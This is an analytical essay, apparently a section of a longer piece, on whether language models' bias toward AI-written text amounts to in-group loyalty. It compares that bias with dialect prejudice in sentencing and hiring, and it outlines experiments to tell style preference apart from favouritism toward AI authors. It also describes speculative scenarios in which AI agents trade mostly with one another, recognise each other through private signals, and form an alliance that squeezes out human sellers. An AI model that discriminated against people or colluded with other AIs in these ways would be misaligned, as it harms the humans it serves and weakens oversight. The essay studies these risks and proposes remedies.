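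The hidden prejudice also affected decisions. The models matched speakers of the dialect to less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the words were in the dialect and 62.1% when the words were in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for the dialect and 22.8% for standard English.

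Training on human feedback changed only what the models said openly. On a scale from −2 to 2, the open descriptions improved from 0.22 in GPT-3, which had no such training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. The associations with the dialect stayed negative, at −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5. Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers know about open racism and train against it, but have not trained models to treat the two dialects equally.

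A model could favour text labelled as human-written and still prefer the style of AI-written text, if its training changed how it responds to a named author but not which style it prefers. Tests that label the author therefore can't rule out a hidden bias towards AI-written text.

Later work qualifies the comparison. *Aligning to What?* (2025) found that every model also openly described African Americans in negative terms, so the prejudice is not hidden in some models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found a stronger dialect bias when models compared two tweets than when they rated each one alone. The product, paper and film tests also used direct comparisons, which may have increased the preference for AI text in the same way.

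### What a preference for style lacks

The dialect study linked the models' reactions to a group as well as a style, because their associations with the dialect matched old stereotypes about Black Americans. Tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text showed that a general dislike of dialects or errors could not explain the results. Larger models predicted the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the whole cause.

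Laurito and colleagues did not establish that models link AI-written text with AI as a group. Researchers could test for this link by adapting the matched guise technique. They would show a model the same content in AI prose and in human prose, ask it to describe each author, and compare those descriptions with its descriptions of AI systems and people. If AI prose made words like "tireless" or "artificial" more likely, the model would be treating the style as a sign of an AI author. If it only made "clear" and "professional" more likely, the style might have no connection with AI as a group.

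Even a successful link would not settle whether a model considers itself a member of the group it favours. The models in the dialect study favoured speakers of standard English, but that is no reason to think they counted themselves as white Americans. They had learned a prejudice that some people hold about others. A model could learn a preference for AI authors in the same way, without considering itself one of them.

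A preference for a style also benefits any human who adopts it. In the simulated shortlisting by Xu and colleagues, the applicants who gained an advantage were all people, and they gained it from a summary written by the model that judged them. A defender of the comparison with dialect prejudice could reply that such prejudice works the same way. A white person who wrote in African American English would presumably be judged more harshly too, but the prejudice would still be racial because it draws on racial stereotypes and falls mostly on Black people.

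That answer is a good reason to describe the models' preference as discrimination. Laurito and colleagues use the word for consequential choices that depend on a candidate's identity but not on anything else relevant to the choice. By that definition, a judge can discriminate against humans without having any idea of a group. But the answer is no reason to describe the preference as loyalty. A loyal member of a group helps other members even when they dress or speak differently, and refuses to help an outsider who imitates them. A judge that responds only to style does the opposite, passing over AI text that reads like a human's and favouring human text that reads like an AI's.

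### A human who writes like an AI and an AI that writes like a human

Suppose a language model must choose between two bids for the same job, one from a human translator and one from an AI agent. Both offer the same quality at the same price. The translator had an AI polish her bid, while the AI agent wrote its own in a chatty style that sounds like a person.

A judge that prefers AI style chooses the translator. A judge that is loyal to AI systems may also choose the translator if the bids are unlabelled, because it may mistake the polished bid for an AI's. When it learns who wrote each bid, it should switch to the AI agent.

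A simple model shows how to measure both influences. Let s be the bonus that the judge gives to AI style, and g the bonus it gives to an author it knows to be an AI. A negative g means that it holds AI authorship against a bid. The researchers tell the judge the true authors in two comparisons:

ordinary case: lead of an AI's polished bid over a human's chatty bid = s + g

swapped case: lead of a human's polished bid over an AI's chatty bid = s − g

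Adding the two leads gives 2s, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2g. If the polished bid leads by 0.3 points in the ordinary case and by 0.5 in the swapped case, then s is 0.4 and g is −0.1, so this judge favours AI prose but scores AI authors slightly lower. It would still choose the AI's bid in the ordinary case, so without the swap a researcher could easily mistake its preference for AI prose for favouritism towards AI authors.

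Experiments that vary the text and the label separately already suggest this combination. In the test with health questions, all eight models gave higher ratings to GPT-4o's answers and also to answers labelled as human-written. A positive g would support group identification only if the judge had no reason to treat AI authorship as a sign of good work. Researchers could remove that reason by asking the judge to divide a bonus between the two bidders after both have finished the work equally well.

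*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using only features of style could distinguish AI-written from human text with over 90% accuracy in nearly every test. Text that an AI has only edited has no such consistent signature. The translator's bid may therefore keep much of her own style, and the bonus would depend on how heavily the AI had revised it. But even light changes can be enough to earn the bonus, since large models usually preferred the revised CV summaries to the originals.

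A judge may mistake an AI agent's chatty bid for a human's. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether models could distinguish students' chat messages from those of current AI models told to sound like a private group chat. Most of the chat-trained judges took long words, many nouns and adjectives, and difficult sentences as signs of an AI. In this test those features pointed to the students, while the AI messages had more verbs and a more varied vocabulary. The paper suggests that the judges may have learned an outdated stereotype from descriptions of earlier, more formal assistants. If so, a judge trying to favour AIs could reject them when their messages are unlabelled.

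Results differ for other models and texts. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the most advanced models can tell from a single text whether a human or an AI wrote it. But they sometimes attribute text by newer open models to Claude or GPT. The open models may have learned from Claude's or GPT's output, or recent models from several companies may share a dense style. A judge could therefore know that an author is an AI without knowing which one.

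### AI agents that trade mostly with one another

Whether models only prefer AI-written text or are loyal to AI systems affects which dangers are realistic. The gate tax arises when AI systems remain assistants and people can pay for help with their writing. Laurito and colleagues also describe a more speculative future in which AI agents, or companies built around their own private models, buy and sell independently. Other people might then have no access to the best writing models. Agents that prefer text by those models would gradually trade more with one another, and human workers and sellers would lose their place in the economy.

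This outcome can arise without any plan to exclude people, and even if no agent knows or cares who is human, because the effect of a modest preference can compound. As an invented example, suppose that human and AI sellers offer equally good products, that buyers choose the AI-written offer 60% of the time, and that each seller's past sales determine how often buyers see its next offer. The ratio of AI sales to human sales then grows by a factor of 1.5 each round. The human sellers' share of sales falls from half to 40% in the first round, 31% in the second and 23% in the third.

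Laurito and colleagues suggest several ways people's losses could accumulate. People who lose sales have less capital to invest, and agents that deal mainly with similar agents form networks that people can't easily enter. Eventually, human sellers might become less reliable partners because they have fewer resources, which would give even an unbiased buyer reason to avoid them.

Competition could limit the damage. In a theory by the economist Gary Becker, biased employers lose their influence over time in a perfectly competitive market. In later theories, bias can persist when competition is imperfect. A preference that most models share would be especially hard for competition to remove, because few buyers would be free of it.

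### What an alliance would require

AI systems would need more than these preferences to form an alliance against humans. They would have to know which other agents were AIs and favour them for that reason, even if they or their tasks suffered. The most advanced models may already be able to tell when an unlabelled text was written by an AI. Evidence that they would favour other AIs in this way is much weaker. In one experiment, models gave up computing time for another AI, but no human was competing for it.

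Models that expect others to reason as they do can cooperate for their own gain, so cooperation among AIs is not sufficient evidence of loyalty either. A stricter test would let an agent help either a person or another AI, with the same setback to its own task. Both would have the same need and ask in the same style, and the agent would know which was which. An agent that consistently accepted the setback to help the AI but refused to accept it for the person would show the favouritism that an alliance requires.

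The two problems also need different remedies. Rewriting every offer in one neutral style before a judge reads it should weaken a bias towards AI prose, but it would do little against agents that recognise one another by name or through a private signal. When several models work together, Soffer and colleagues recommend collecting each model's judgement before it sees the others' answers, and having an outside system verify any identity that an agent claims.
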